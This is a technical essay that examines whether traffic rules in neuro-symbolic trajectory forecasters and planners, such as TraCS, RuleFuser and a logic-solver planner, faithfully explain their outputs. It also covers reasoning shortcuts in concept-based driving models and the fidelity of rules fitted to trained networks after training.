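Kohaut and colleagues applied TraCS to three recent forecasters, DeMo, Polaris and QCNet, on 24,984 test scenes from Argoverse 2. Their main score is the ADE of the most probable candidate plus a Brier-style penalty $(1-c)^2$ on its probability $c$. Without TraCS, the forecasters scored between 2.07 and 2.19. The table shows the average changes, where negative numbers are improvements.

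| How the rule counts | DeMo | Polaris | QCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gate | −0.0039 | −0.0061 | −0.0047 |
| Always on | +0.0312 | +0.0842 | +0.0088 |
| Learned gate, rule scores shuffled across scenes | +0.0149 | +0.0252 | +0.0035 |
| Ideal gate | −0.0808 | −0.1199 | −0.0425 |

The learned gate improved the original scores by only 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. (The paper's main results imply slightly different gains of 0.0058, 0.0056 and 0.0050, which are also small.) Applying the rule in every scene made all three forecasters worse. An ideal gate, which always chooses correctly whether to apply the rule, would produce far larger gains. The learned gate achieved between 5 and 11 per cent of those gains.

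The shuffled version is the most informative about faithfulness. Each scene kept its gate decision but received the rule scores of a different scene, which made the forecasts worse. The borrowed scores should have helped if any change to the network's probabilities were enough to produce the improvement, so this result is good evidence that the content of the rules matters on average.

An average over thousands of scenes can't show that the rule decided a particular forecast. It combines scenes where the rule reversed the order of the candidates, scenes where it reinforced the leading candidate, and the many scenes where it had no effect. If the gate opened in one scene out of ten and the rule helped there, the average would improve, and shuffling could turn that improvement into a loss. The rule still wouldn't have affected the other nine forecasts.

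The right test for a single forecast is to set $w$ to zero and compare the results. TraCS keeps the network's original probabilities, and the combining step can run about 6,000 times a second, so a developer could display the rules' influence beside every explanation with almost no extra computation. That influence would probably be large in one scene that Kohaut and colleagues illustrate, in which a bus went straight through a four-way intersection. DeMo gave none of its six candidates a clearly higher probability than the rest, and the rules moved the correct one from the lowest probability to the highest.

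It is also unclear how much of the average gain reflects better forecasts. When the score uses only the most probable candidate, the penalty $(1-c)^2$ falls whenever the forecaster becomes more confident, even if that candidate is wrong. In the worked scene, where the rule raised "yield" from 0.80 to 0.94, the penalty would drop by about 0.036, nine times DeMo's average gain, even if the car then drove straight through.

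A version of the score that considers all six candidates is harder to improve in this way, because its penalty depends on the probability of the candidate closest to the truth. The gains on that version were 0.0013 for DeMo, 0.0017 for Polaris and 0.0001 for QCNet. Kohaut and colleagues acknowledge that TraCS sometimes selects a slightly less accurate trajectory with greater confidence. The shuffle test doesn't fully separate the effect of the rules from the effect of higher confidence, since borrowed scores probably agree with the network less often and so raise its confidence less. A better control would sharpen the network's own probabilities by the same amount without using the rules.

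The benefit also varies by road user. On the main score, TraCS improved forecasts for pedestrians by 0.5 to 2.1 per cent and for buses by 0.6 to 1.7 per cent, but for cars by only 0.1 or 0.2 per cent. This fits the content of the rules, since four of the seven concern only pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or buses, and a car satisfies those four whatever it does. The rules are therefore least likely to explain forecasts for cars, the most common road users in the data.

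Kohaut and colleagues focus more on the difficult scenes. In the tenth of scenes where the original forecasters did worst, the average gain was between 0.044 and 0.088. Any method that shifts probability between candidates should produce some of this gain, because in scenes selected for a bad leading candidate, most alternatives are better. Shuffled scores would have been a useful comparison here as well.

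### What the rule leaves unexplained

Even when the rule determines the order of the candidate trajectories, it doesn't show how they were produced. The network generated all of them, including the exact point where the "yield" trajectory stops. It also produced their original probabilities, and how it computed them remains hidden.

A missing candidate can make a rule appear to support the opposite of its purpose. Suppose the network proposes only "proceed" and "swerve", with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29, and the rule's scores for them are again in a ratio of two to one. With the gate open, the probability of "proceed" rises to 0.83. The yield rule has increased the probability that the car will not yield, because proceeding complies slightly better than swerving. The rule's influence is 0.12. Explaining that increase as "because of the yield rule" would be literally true but very misleading.

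Kohaut and colleagues also treat all seven rules as one condition, which a trajectory satisfies only if it satisfies every rule. The resulting score doesn't show which rule lowered it. To isolate a specific rule's effect, a developer would have to remove only that rule and recalculate the scores.

The gate is a more serious problem because the rule has no effect unless the gate opens, and a reader cannot tell why it opens. Its 43 summary numbers mostly describe the two sets of probabilities: how spread out they are, how far they agree, and how large the top candidate's lead is. None of them encodes whether a pedestrian is nearby or the map contains a crosswalk. That information can reach the gate only indirectly, through the scores or the network's learned features.

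A version of the gate without the learned features did about as well, with gains of 0.0038, 0.0051 and 0.0056. Developers could therefore use this simpler gate, although it still passes its 43 inputs through several layers of a neural network. When Kohaut and colleagues trained the simpler gate on QCNet's forecasts and used it with Polaris, it made the score worse by 0.0292. The rules and the traffic were the same for both forecasters, so a gate that had learned when drivers obey the rules should have transferred reasonably well. This one had probably learned when QCNet makes mistakes.

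"Yield" overtook "proceed" in that scene because the rule favoured yielding and because a neural network estimated that the rule would improve this forecaster's prediction. A display would normally show only the first reason.

### Other ways of combining rules and networks

In TraCS, the last operation on the probabilities is an explicit multiplication. Many other systems place a learned component after the rule, which makes the rule's effect harder to trace.

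NeSyMoF, the forecaster mentioned earlier that derives its rules from a network's encodings, seems to be one of them. Doula and colleagues presented it at a robotics conference in 2024. According to Kohaut and colleagues, who developed a competing system, it leaves the final weighting of the candidates to the network. Their account is brief and second-hand, but if it is accurate, the network could follow the rules closely, ignore them or use them in some unexpected way, and reading the rules would not reveal which. To find out, a developer would have to change the rules' output to the final stage and observe the forecast.

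*Differentiable Logic Layer for Rule Guided Trajectory Prediction* (Li, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) places a logic layer after the neural network. The layer adjusts the network's initial trajectory to satisfy a traffic rule more fully. The rule's influence can be measured as the distance between the trajectory that enters the layer and the one that leaves it. However, training signals also pass back through the layer into the network, so the initial trajectory may already reflect the rule.

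*Multi-Predictor Fusion* (Veer, Sharma and Pavone, 2023) runs a rule-based forecaster alongside a learned one, Trajectron++. The rule-based forecaster ranks possible paths by four rules, in order of importance: avoid collisions, stay near the centre of the lane, point along the lane and keep to the speed limit. A path earns a fixed number of points for each rule it satisfies, and each rule is worth more than all the less important ones combined. If the rules were worth 81, 27, 9 and 3 points, for example, a path that satisfied only the collision rule would score 81 and beat a path that collided but satisfied the other three, which would score 39. A small additional term reflects how comfortably the path satisfies each rule. The program then converts the points into probabilities.

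The combined system returns 20 trajectories, some from each forecaster. It keeps a running estimate of which one fits the road user better, and updates it every half second by comparing their earlier forecasts with what the road user did. With $b^{l}$ and $b^{r}$ as the current shares of the learned and rule-based forecasters, and $\Gamma^{l}$ and $\Gamma^{r}$ as measures of how well each predicted the latest movement, the new share of the learned forecaster is

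$$b^{l}_{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\alpha^{\eta}}{1+\alpha^{\eta}}+\gamma\, b^{l}_{0},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\Gamma^{l}\,b^{l}}{\Gamma^{r}\,b^{r}} .$$

Veer and colleagues used $\eta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.02$ and an initial share $b^{l}_{0}$ of 0.5. With these settings, the shares barely move. If the learned forecaster fits the latest movement four times as well, its share rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and repeating the same evidence indefinitely would raise it only to about 0.54. A hundredfold advantage would raise it to at most 0.62. In practice, the rules therefore supply roughly half the trajectories, whether or not they suit the scene.

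Mixing improved accuracy. On one data set, nuPlan-mini, the closest of the 20 combined trajectories had an average error of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.87 for Trajectron++ and 0.96 for the rules alone. Mixing also makes explanation easier in one respect, because each trajectory has a known source. If a trajectory came from the rule-based forecaster, the rules did select it from a set of possible paths.

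The rules still don't fully explain the path, because the program first has to decide which lane the driver is following, and it picks the one closest in position and direction. In one example from Veer and colleagues, it picked a lane that turned right, but the driver turned left. "Stays near the centre of the lane" faithfully described how the program scored the path, but the choice of lane did more to determine where the path went.

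*RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) gives the rules more weight in unfamiliar scenes. It extends the list to seven rules, including obeying traffic lights and staying on the road. The forecaster divides a fixed number of imaginary past examples among the candidate trajectories according to how well each one follows the rules. A network then estimates how many real training examples support each candidate, and the system adds the two counts.

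Using the crosswalk numbers again, suppose the rules have a budget of 10, with 7 for "yield", 2 for "proceed" and 1 for "swerve". In a familiar scene, the network might contribute counts of 30, 50 and 20. The totals are 37, 52 and 21, so "yield" has a probability of 0.34, and the rules have an influence of only 0.04. In an unfamiliar scene, the network might contribute 3, 5 and 2. The totals are then 10, 7 and 3, "yield" leads with 0.50, and the influence is 0.20. The preferences of the network and the rules are the same in both scenes, but the scenes differ in how familiar they are to the network. An explanation that mentioned only traffic rules would omit this difference.

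Patrikar and colleagues trained the forecaster on data from Boston, where people drive on the right, and tested it both there and in Singapore, where people drive on the left. In Singapore, adding the rules cut the share of most probable trajectories that left the road from 6.6 to 3.0 per cent. In Boston, the share fell only from 5.6 to 5.0 per cent. This pattern is expected if the rules help more in unfamiliar traffic. The rules also slightly raised the average distance error in both cities, by 0.05 metres for the most probable trajectory.

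RuleFuser's network also adjusts the shape of each candidate trajectory after the rules have scored it, so a trajectory that stayed on the road when scored could leave the road in the final forecast. To check that a rule explains the final trajectory, a developer would have to score the adjusted version as well.

Some models use rules only during training. Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, use a language model to turn driving rules into artificial training labels. They train a forecaster first on these labels and then on real recordings, with a penalty for moving too far from what it learned from the rules. As with a rule in the training loss, the finished network contains no separate rule to switch off, so nobody can measure the rule's influence on a single forecast.

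### A planner with a logic solver

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) builds rules into a planner. Cameras supply facts such as an object's distance and the time until a collision. A language model uses these facts to propose three to six rules for the current moment, each with a recommended action and speed. A logic solver then chooses one recommendation, always putting emergencies ahead of precautions, and precautions ahead of traffic law and efficiency. The result is a short decision such as "yield, target speed zero".

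The decision doesn't determine the trajectory directly. The planner converts it into a set of learned numbers, which influence the network's choice of path, and into a learned adjustment to the car's starting speed. The network also chooses the acceleration and steering, and a simple physical model of a car turns them into a path. Finally, the network adds its own correction:

$$\tau_{\text{final}}=\tau_{\text{physics}}+\lambda\tanh(\tau_{\text{residual}}).$$

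The factor $\lambda$ limits the size of the correction, but the formula does not require the final path to follow the solver's decision. Training penalizes sideways corrections ten times as heavily as corrections along the direction of travel. This prevents unrealistic sliding but leaves the network most freedom in the direction that matters for braking.

Wei and AbdAlmageed present a pedestrian scene as an example of reasoning that engineers can trace. The car is travelling at 6.9 metres per second when a pedestrian crosses 4.5 metres ahead. The solver decides on "yield, target speed zero", the planner lowers the starting speed by about 2 metres per second, and the network begins to brake at about 2 metres per second squared. The resulting path slows down, as the decision requires. But if the braking stayed at its initial value, the planned path would need about 6 metres to stop, more than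 the distance to the pedestrian. A target speed of zero therefore does not ensure that the car stops in time, because the learned steps after the decision determine how hard it brakes.

Wei and AbdAlmageed started from MomAD, a planner that has no rules but also slows down in this scene. They argue that their system can give a reason for slowing down and MomAD can't. But MomAD's behaviour shows that a network can learn to slow down here without the rule. They don't report how their own planner behaves in the same scene with the solver's decision removed or replaced by "keep lane, normal speed", which would be the useful comparison.

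Their overall results include a version without the solver. With the solver, the collision rate fell from 0.11 to 0.075 per cent and the average distance from the recorded path fell from 0.58 to 0.57 metres. This is weaker evidence than the shuffle test for TraCS, because the version with the solver also received a second stage of training, so the rules may not be responsible for the whole improvement. The test also covers only 150 short scenes, so the difference in collisions probably comes from a few moments. The collisions are hypothetical too, because the test compares planned paths with recorded traffic that can't react to them.

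The language model needs about a second per camera frame, so for a real car Wei and AbdAlmageed suggest running the solver continuously and updating the rules less often. The solver could then base its decision on rules that the language model wrote for an earlier moment, before the pedestrian stepped out.

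## Symbols that do not mean what their names say

A rule can determine a model's output and still give a false account of it, because the concepts in the rule may not match their names. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network estimates from a camera image whether each is present, and a logic program applies the rule to the estimates. A pedestrian steps onto the road while the light is green, but the network's "red light" detector fires, so the program concludes "stop" and the car correctly stops. The display shows "red light" as the explanation. The program applied the rule as written, and the rule influenced the output, so of the three claims in "because of the rule", only the one about what the concepts mean is false.

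This is a reasoning shortcut, which Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) define in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* as a case in which a model predicts accurately and follows its rules while its concepts are tied to the wrong things. It usually arises because people label the training images with the correct action but not the facts behind it, since labelling every light and pedestrian is expensive. The concepts can then take on any meaning that leads to the right actions.

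### Why accuracy and compliance miss the error

A common design adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts that lead to an action under the rule. For the stopping rule, with $c$ as a combination of concept values and $x$ as the image,

$$P(\text{stop}\mid x)=\sum_{c\,:\,\text{pedestrian}\,\lor\,\text{red light}}P(c\mid x).$$

Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and treats them as independent. The car goes only if both are absent, so the probability of stopping is $1-0.1\times0.8=0.92$. A network that swapped the two concepts, giving 0.2 to "red light" and 0.9 to "pedestrian", would also stop with probability 0.92. Training scores only the probability of the correct action, so it doesn't favor either version. The two versions also give matching results on every other image, so collecting more images doesn't help.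 A test set doesn't help either if it uses the same rule and scores only the actions.

Compliance is no better as a check, because it compares the action with the model's own concepts rather than with the road. DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, gives zero probability to any action that contradicts its concepts, so it would comply perfectly with the stopping rule even if it had swapped its concepts of pedestrians and red lights. Marconato and colleagues point out that the problem extends to formal verification. An engineer might set out to prove that a car always stops when a pedestrian is on the road, but the proof would only show that the car stops when the "pedestrian" detector fires.

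Concepts that a program calculates, such as the distances in TraCS, are much less exposed to this problem, because a formula fixes their meaning.

### Counting the possible meanings

The number of shortcuts depends on how many different situations call for the same action. With two facts, there are four situations.

| On the road | Correct action | Concept values that lead to this action |
|---|---|---|
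| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Both | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |

A deterministic remapping assigns one set of concept values to each real situation, so there are $4^4=256$ possible remappings. To get every action right, the network must output "neither" on an empty road, but it can output any of the other three combinations in each of the remaining three situations. That leaves $1\times3\times3\times3=27$ remappings, of which one is the intended reading and 26 are shortcuts.

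Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved the general version. If $g$ is the real situation, $\alpha(g)$ the concept values that the network reports for it, and $\beta$ the rule, then the number of remappings that fit the training data is

$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\}.$$

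The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. When all situations occur in training, an action that follows from $M$ combinations of concepts multiplies the total by $M^M$, so the total grows fast. Adding a "green light" concept that the stopping rule ignores gives two combinations for "go" and six for "stop", which raises the total from 27 to $2^2\times6^6=186{,}624$.

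Some of the 26 shortcuts are mild. In one, the network's only mistake is reporting a red light as well as a pedestrian when only a pedestrian is there. But in 20 of the 26, both names are wrong in at least one situation. The count covers meanings that training can't rule out, but it doesn't measure how likely a network is to learn each one. It also leaves out mixtures, such as a network that reports each concept half the time when it sees a pedestrian.

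The result changes if each concept has its own detector that receives only the evidence for that concept. The pedestrian detector gets no information about the traffic light, and the red-light detector gets none about pedestrians. Each detector can be correct, inverted, always on or always off, which makes 16 possible pairs. On an empty road, both must stay off or the car would stop. When there is only a pedestrian, the red-light detector stays off as before, so the pedestrian detector has to fire to stop the car. By the same reasoning, the red-light detector has to fire when there is only a red light. The only pair that meets all these conditions is the one in which both detectors are correct.

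This argument needs all four situations to occur in training. Suppose the recordings come from junctions where pedestrians cross only while cars have a red light, so that "pedestrian without red light" never appears. The empty road still requires that neither detector fires, and the red light alone still requires a working red-light detector. But whenever a pedestrian appears, the red light is already enough to stop the car. Two pairs of detectors therefore get every training image right, the intended pair and one in which the pedestrian detector never fires. A test set from the same junctions would not distinguish them. With the second pair, the car would drive on when a pedestrian stepped out at a green light.

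Developers can do this counting before they train a model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tests that includes a program to turn the question into a logical formula and count its solutions. For a rule that requires three facts to hold at once, the program counted 6 possible mappings when the training data covered every combination. With a single training example, it counted 48 or 336, depending on that example's label.

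### Shortcuts in driving data

Networks do learn these shortcuts, at least on small problems. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained models to add two handwritten digits. The training data included every pair of digits but labelled only their sums. For each of three neuro-symbolic methods, they collected 30 models that predicted the sums almost perfectly. Between 83 and 100 per cent of these models had learned the wrong digits.

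For driving, the main evidence comes from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. It has 16,082 images for training and 4,572 for testing. For each image, a model has to decide whether it is safe to move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The rules connect these actions to 21 concepts. For example, a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle requires a stop, and a car that has to stop may not move forward. The images also have concept labels, which researchers can withhold during training and use afterwards to check what the model's concepts mean.

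Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the actions alone. They evaluated it with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. On a scale of 0 to 100, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts.

Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept score, since pedestrians and traffic lights can also be hard to see. Detectors trained directly on the concept labels reached only 60.3, which may be close to the limit for this network and these labels. DeepProbLog still scored 21 points lower. Its errors also suggest shortcuts, because for some actions it reported the same combination of concepts whatever was on the road, which is hard to explain by poor visibility.

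The images in BDD-OIA are fixed, so researchers can't use them to create new situations. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore built SDD-OIA, a synthetic version with the same actions, concepts and rules. Their program picks an action, then a set of facts that requires it, and then renders a 3D traffic scene in which those facts are true. This lets researchers control which combinations of facts a model is trained on.

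SDD-OIA also made it possible to test a thought experiment by Marconato and colleagues. A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights might drive safely as long as it must stop for both. If an engineer reuses its detectors in an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on. Of the 27 remappings that fit the original rule, 15 would make this mistake in at least one situation with a pedestrian, assuming that the ambulance stops only for pedestrians. The mistake can occur even though the new rule has no fault and uses the word "pedestrian" correctly.

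In the test, Bortolotti and colleagues added an "emergency" fact that switches the car to different rules for stopping and turning. They compared three models without explicit traffic rules to DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, a method that gives facts degrees of truth. The table shows average F1 scores over ten training runs.

| Model | Actions, original rules | Actions, ambulance rules | Concepts |
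|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 62 | 49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 72 | 46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 60 | 45 | 61 |
| Ordinary neural network | 93 | 47 | 44 |
| Network using CLIP | 90 | 81 | 43 |

(The concept bottleneck predicts actions from concepts with a simple learned formula, and had concept labels for about 700 examples. CLIP is a large image model that others had already trained. For the last two models, the researchers had to estimate the concepts from the networks' internal activity.)

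DeepProbLog's action score fell by 18 points. Its actions depend only on its concepts and the rules, so the additional errors probably come from wrong concepts that were harmless under the original rules, as in the ambulance example. DeepProbLog also left 86 per cent of the possible concept combinations unused, which suggests that it had merged facts that the new rules treat differently.

The fall in the score is a poor measure of shortcuts in general, though. The network using CLIP had the lowest concept score in the table but lost the fewest points, while the ordinary network lost 46 points even though it had no explicit rule to misapply. The score also averages over all actions, so it doesn't show how often a vehicle would have driven towards a pedestrian. An ambulance that stops unnecessarily because it mistakes a red light for a pedestrian also loses points.

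### From driving actions to trajectories

The task in BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA is to predict which actions are safe for the car itself. Neither involves trajectories or forecasts of other road users, so results on them are only indirect evidence about models that produce such outputs.

The basic argument applies to forecasts as well as actions, because shortcuts are possible whenever different facts lead to the same output. If a rule predicts that a driver will slow down for a pedestrian or for a braking car ahead, a forecasting model could learn to confuse the two and still predict the slowing correctly.

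A trajectory contains more detail than the word "stop", which could rule out some confusions between concepts. For example, drivers stop at the line for a red light but may stop anywhere for a pedestrian. But in many systems, the rule supplies only a general decision, and a network works out the details. The planner by Wei and AbdAlmageed, for instance, turns "yield, target speed zero" into a path using learned steps. If the network can find the stopping point from its other inputs, the path can be right even if the concept in the rule is wrong.

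Forecasters face a problem similar to the missing combination, because a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk and a car already braking often appear together in recorded traffic. A learned "pedestrian waiting" concept could respond to the braking instead and still fit most recordings, since braking is a good sign that the driver will yield. The forecaster would go wrong when a driver hadn't noticed the pedestrian, and its explanations would be wrong much more often than its forecasts. This is a risk for models with learned concepts, such as NeSyMoF, although none of these experiments tested it.

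The exact counts do not carry over to forecasting rules, because they assume that the facts determine the output, and some drivers yield to a pedestrian while others don't. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that without this assumption, there can be other shortcuts that are not mixtures of the deterministic ones. A count of one would therefore be less reassuring for a forecasting rule than for the stopping rule.

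### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. If people label every concept in every combination, only the intended meanings fit the data. On BDD-OIA, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, while its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The loss makes sense, because a network trained without these labels can use its concepts in whatever way best predicts the actions. A developer who selects models by action score alone would therefore choose the model without concept labels, which gives worse explanations.

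Labels help only if they record what the concept's name describes, and in BDD-OIA this is doubtful. Bortolotti and colleagues describe its concepts as indicating that obstacles are present, whereas *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes them as the reasons behind each action. If annotators recorded reasons, they would label a pedestrian who caused the car to stop but not one walking along the pavement. A detector trained on these labels would learn to detect "a pedestrian who makes the car stop". The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian" would then be almost circular, because the concept would already contain the conclusion. A detector that correctly found the person on the pavement would also be marked wrong, so its concept score would understate how well it recognises pedestrians.

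The labels for left turns have a clearer fault. Marconato and colleagues found many images in which turning left was allowed but the annotators had marked the concepts needed for it as absent. All versions of DeepProbLog, even those trained on concept labels, learned to predict that these concepts were absent.

Separate detectors need no additional labels. In the experiment with handwritten digits, processing each digit separately cut the share of models with shortcuts from at least 83 per cent to zero. But separate processing depends on complete data, as the crosswalk example did. When Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, none of which mixed even and odd digits, the models could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right. With separate processing, the three methods scored between 85 and 99 for sums and below 1 for digits.

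Separation is also harder in road scenes, because pedestrians and traffic lights can be anywhere in a dashcam image, while two handwritten digits sit side by side and are easy to cut apart. A developer could first crop the image around each object, but the cropping program would already have to tell a pedestrian from a traffic light, and would normally have learned this from labels.

Another option is to train the same concepts on a second task with different rules. If the car in the stopping example also learned from emergencies in which it must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights, only 4 of the 27 remappings would remain, and in all four "pedestrian" means pedestrian. "Red light" would still be uncertain when a pedestrian is present, because the car must then stop under both rules whatever the light. This approach worked very well on digits for Marconato and colleagues, whose models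 scored above 98 for concepts when they learned addition and multiplication together. For driving, the obstacle is finding a second set of rules and recordings of people following them.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method tries to get more out of a small number of labels. For each concept, the network converts the labelled examples into points in an abstract space and averages them to form a prototype. It then classifies a new image by its distance to each prototype. With $z$ as the point for the new image and $m_c$ as the prototype for concept $c$, the probability is

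$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert z-m_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(-\lVert z-m_{c'}\rVert^2)} .$$

The network still learns from the rules, but the labelled examples now affect every update, including those from images without concept labels. This makes it harder for a concept to drift from its examples. On the task with 16 pairs of digits, one labelled image per digit raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96.

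The gains on real driving images were much smaller. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images from BDD-OIA, less than 1 per cent of the training set, and the average concept score rose from 8 to 16. The spread around these averages was 13 and 15 points, so the increase is uncertain. Their starting score is far below the 39.4 in the 2023 experiments, so results from the two papers aren't directly comparable. The share of concept combinations that the model never used fell more convincingly, from 82 to 35 per cent. The overall result may be weak because the method works best when examples of a concept form a compact group. Handwritten sevens probably do, but obstacles on a road vary far more in size, shape and distance.

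Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, take a different approach. BEARS leaves the ambiguity in place and makes the model uncertain about the concepts that it affects. It trains several concept networks in turn, and rewards each one for predicting the right actions while disagreeing with the others about the concepts. The $t$-th network maximises

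$$\log P_t(y\mid x)+\gamma_1\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}p_j\Big)+\gamma_2\,H(p_t),$$

where $y$ is the correct action and $p_t$ is the network's distribution over combinations of concepts. The KL term measures how far this distribution is from the average of the networks so far, $H$ measures its own uncertainty, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each term counts.

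Suppose one network classifies a lone pedestrian as "pedestrian only" and another classifies it as "red light only". The average gives each combination a probability of 0.5. Both combinations require a stop, so the probability of stopping is still 1. Averaging the combinations rather than the separate concepts is important because treating the two concepts as independent, each with a probability of 0.5, would leave a 0.25 chance that neither was present and lower the probability of stopping to 0.75.

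On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog was confident in its concept predictions, but they were often wrong. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy, known as calibration error, was 84 per cent across all concepts. BEARS reduced it to 58 per cent overall, and from 75 to 14 per cent for the concepts that govern moving forward and stopping. A group of networks that were not rewarded for disagreeing about concepts reduced it only to 79 per cent overall. But training time grows in proportion to the number of networks, and the researchers used between 5 and 10.

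BEARS can also reduce the number of labels needed, because its uncertainty helps identify the concepts that most need them. In a task with coloured shapes, the researchers requested labels where its uncertainty was highest. After 50 requests, concept accuracy was above 90 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent when they chose examples at random or used the uncertainty of DeepProbLog alone.

When the pedestrian steps out at a green light, a display based on BEARS could give the reason for stopping as "a pedestrian or a red light". That is less informative than "red light", but it is true. If the same detectors were later used in an ambulance, the model would give stopping a probability of only 0.5 in an emergency, and an engineer could program the vehicle to stop whenever the model was this uncertain.

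## Rules fitted to a model after training

Many forecasters contain no traffic rules, so an analyst who wants a readable reason for their forecasts has to fit a rule to the trained network. The network does not use this rule to make its forecasts, so the rule can explain the network only by describing it accurately.

### Extracting a rule and scoring it

*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies, sets three conditions for extracting a description from a trained network. The extraction must leave the network unchanged, the description's predictions must approximate the network's over a chosen range of inputs, and people must be able to read the description. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces the idea to methods such as TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995.

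To extract rules from a forecaster, the analyst runs the model on many recordings and labels each forecast, for example as "slows" or "proceeds". She describes each scene by a short list of readable features, such as whether a pedestrian is near the crosswalk and how fast the car is going. A program then builds a decision tree. It finds the yes-or-no question about these features that best separates "slows" from "proceeds", splits the scenes by the answer, and repeats the process within each group until the tree reaches a size limit. Each path from the top of the tree to a final group, or leaf, is a rule.

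Fidelity is the share of scenes in which the tree and the forecaster give the same label. With $f$ as the forecaster, $g$ as the tree and $\phi(x_i)$ as the readable features of scene $x_i$,

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{g(\phi(x_i))=f(x_i)\}.$$

The $N$ scenes should be ones the program did not use to grow the tree. The formula doesn't include what the real driver did, so a tree gets credit for reproducing the forecaster's mistakes.

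A high fidelity score can be easy to get. If a forecaster predicts "proceeds" in 95 of 100 scenes, the rule "cars always proceed" has a fidelity of 95 per cent. The size of the tree also matters. Stan and colleagues note that compact sets of rules miss unusual cases and large ones become unreadable. Scoring each rule separately also helps. *ReasonX* (2026) does this by defining fidelity at each leaf as the estimated probability that the original model gives the same prediction there.

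Agreement on labels does not measure differences in confidence. If the forecaster gives "slows" a probability of 0.95 and the tree gives it 0.55, they still agree on the label. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a study of medical risk models, compares log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which would differ by 2.7 in this case. A language model that could only query 32 such risk models described them with an average log-odds error of 0.126, or about 3 percentage points for a probability near one half. Its error was highest for neural networks, at 0.269. The study calls this closeness faithfulness, but it compares only outputs, so it measures fidelity in finer detail than label agreement does.

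### Five scenes out of a hundred

Suppose a forecasting model predicts that a car will slow whenever the vehicle in front of it, the lead car, is braking, regardless of pedestrians. An analyst fits the rule "the car slows if a pedestrian is present" to this model. Lead cars often brake because somebody is crossing, so in 95 of her 100 test scenes, a pedestrian and a braking lead car are either both present or both absent.

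| What is in the scene | Scenes | Forecaster | Fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and braking lead car | 50 | Slows | Slows |
| Neither | 45 | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Pedestrian only | 3 | Proceeds | Slows |
| Braking lead car only | 2 | Slows | Proceeds |

The rule's fidelity is 95 per cent, although it gives the wrong cause. Only the five scenes in the last two rows distinguish the two explanations, and the rule fails in all five.

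Scoring each leaf doesn't expose the error here. The rule is right in 50 of the 53 scenes with a pedestrian (94 per cent) and 45 of the 47 without one (96 per cent). It would be more useful to search the recordings for scenes in which the two candidate causes predict different actions and report the rule's fidelity on those alone, which here is zero.

The program would have found a rule with perfect fidelity if the analyst had included the lead car's braking in her list of features. But her definition of braking also matters. Suppose she counts a lead car as braking only when it decelerates at more than 2 metres per second squared, while the network also responds to gentler braking. If seven scenes contain gentle braking, her feature matches the forecaster in 93 scenes, and the program still selects the pedestrian rule.

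A small test set may contain no informative scenes. If they make up 5 per cent of traffic, 20 random scenes have a 36 per cent chance of including none, in which case the pedestrian rule would score 100 per cent. The analyst would need 59 scenes for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Although the five scenes refute the pedestrian rule, they don't prove that the forecaster uses the lead car's braking. The forecaster might respond to something that usually accompanies the braking, such as a shrinking gap between the two cars.

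### Rules about models, rules about drivers and compliance checks

Suppose the recorded driver stopped in one of the three scenes with a pedestrian but no braking lead car, where the forecaster predicted "proceeds". The sentence "Cars slow for pedestrians" then describes the driver correctly but not the forecaster. If the sentence is read as a legal requirement, the forecast trajectory violates it. In the 50 scenes with both a pedestrian and a braking lead car, a forecast of slowing fits all three readings, so they are easy to confuse.

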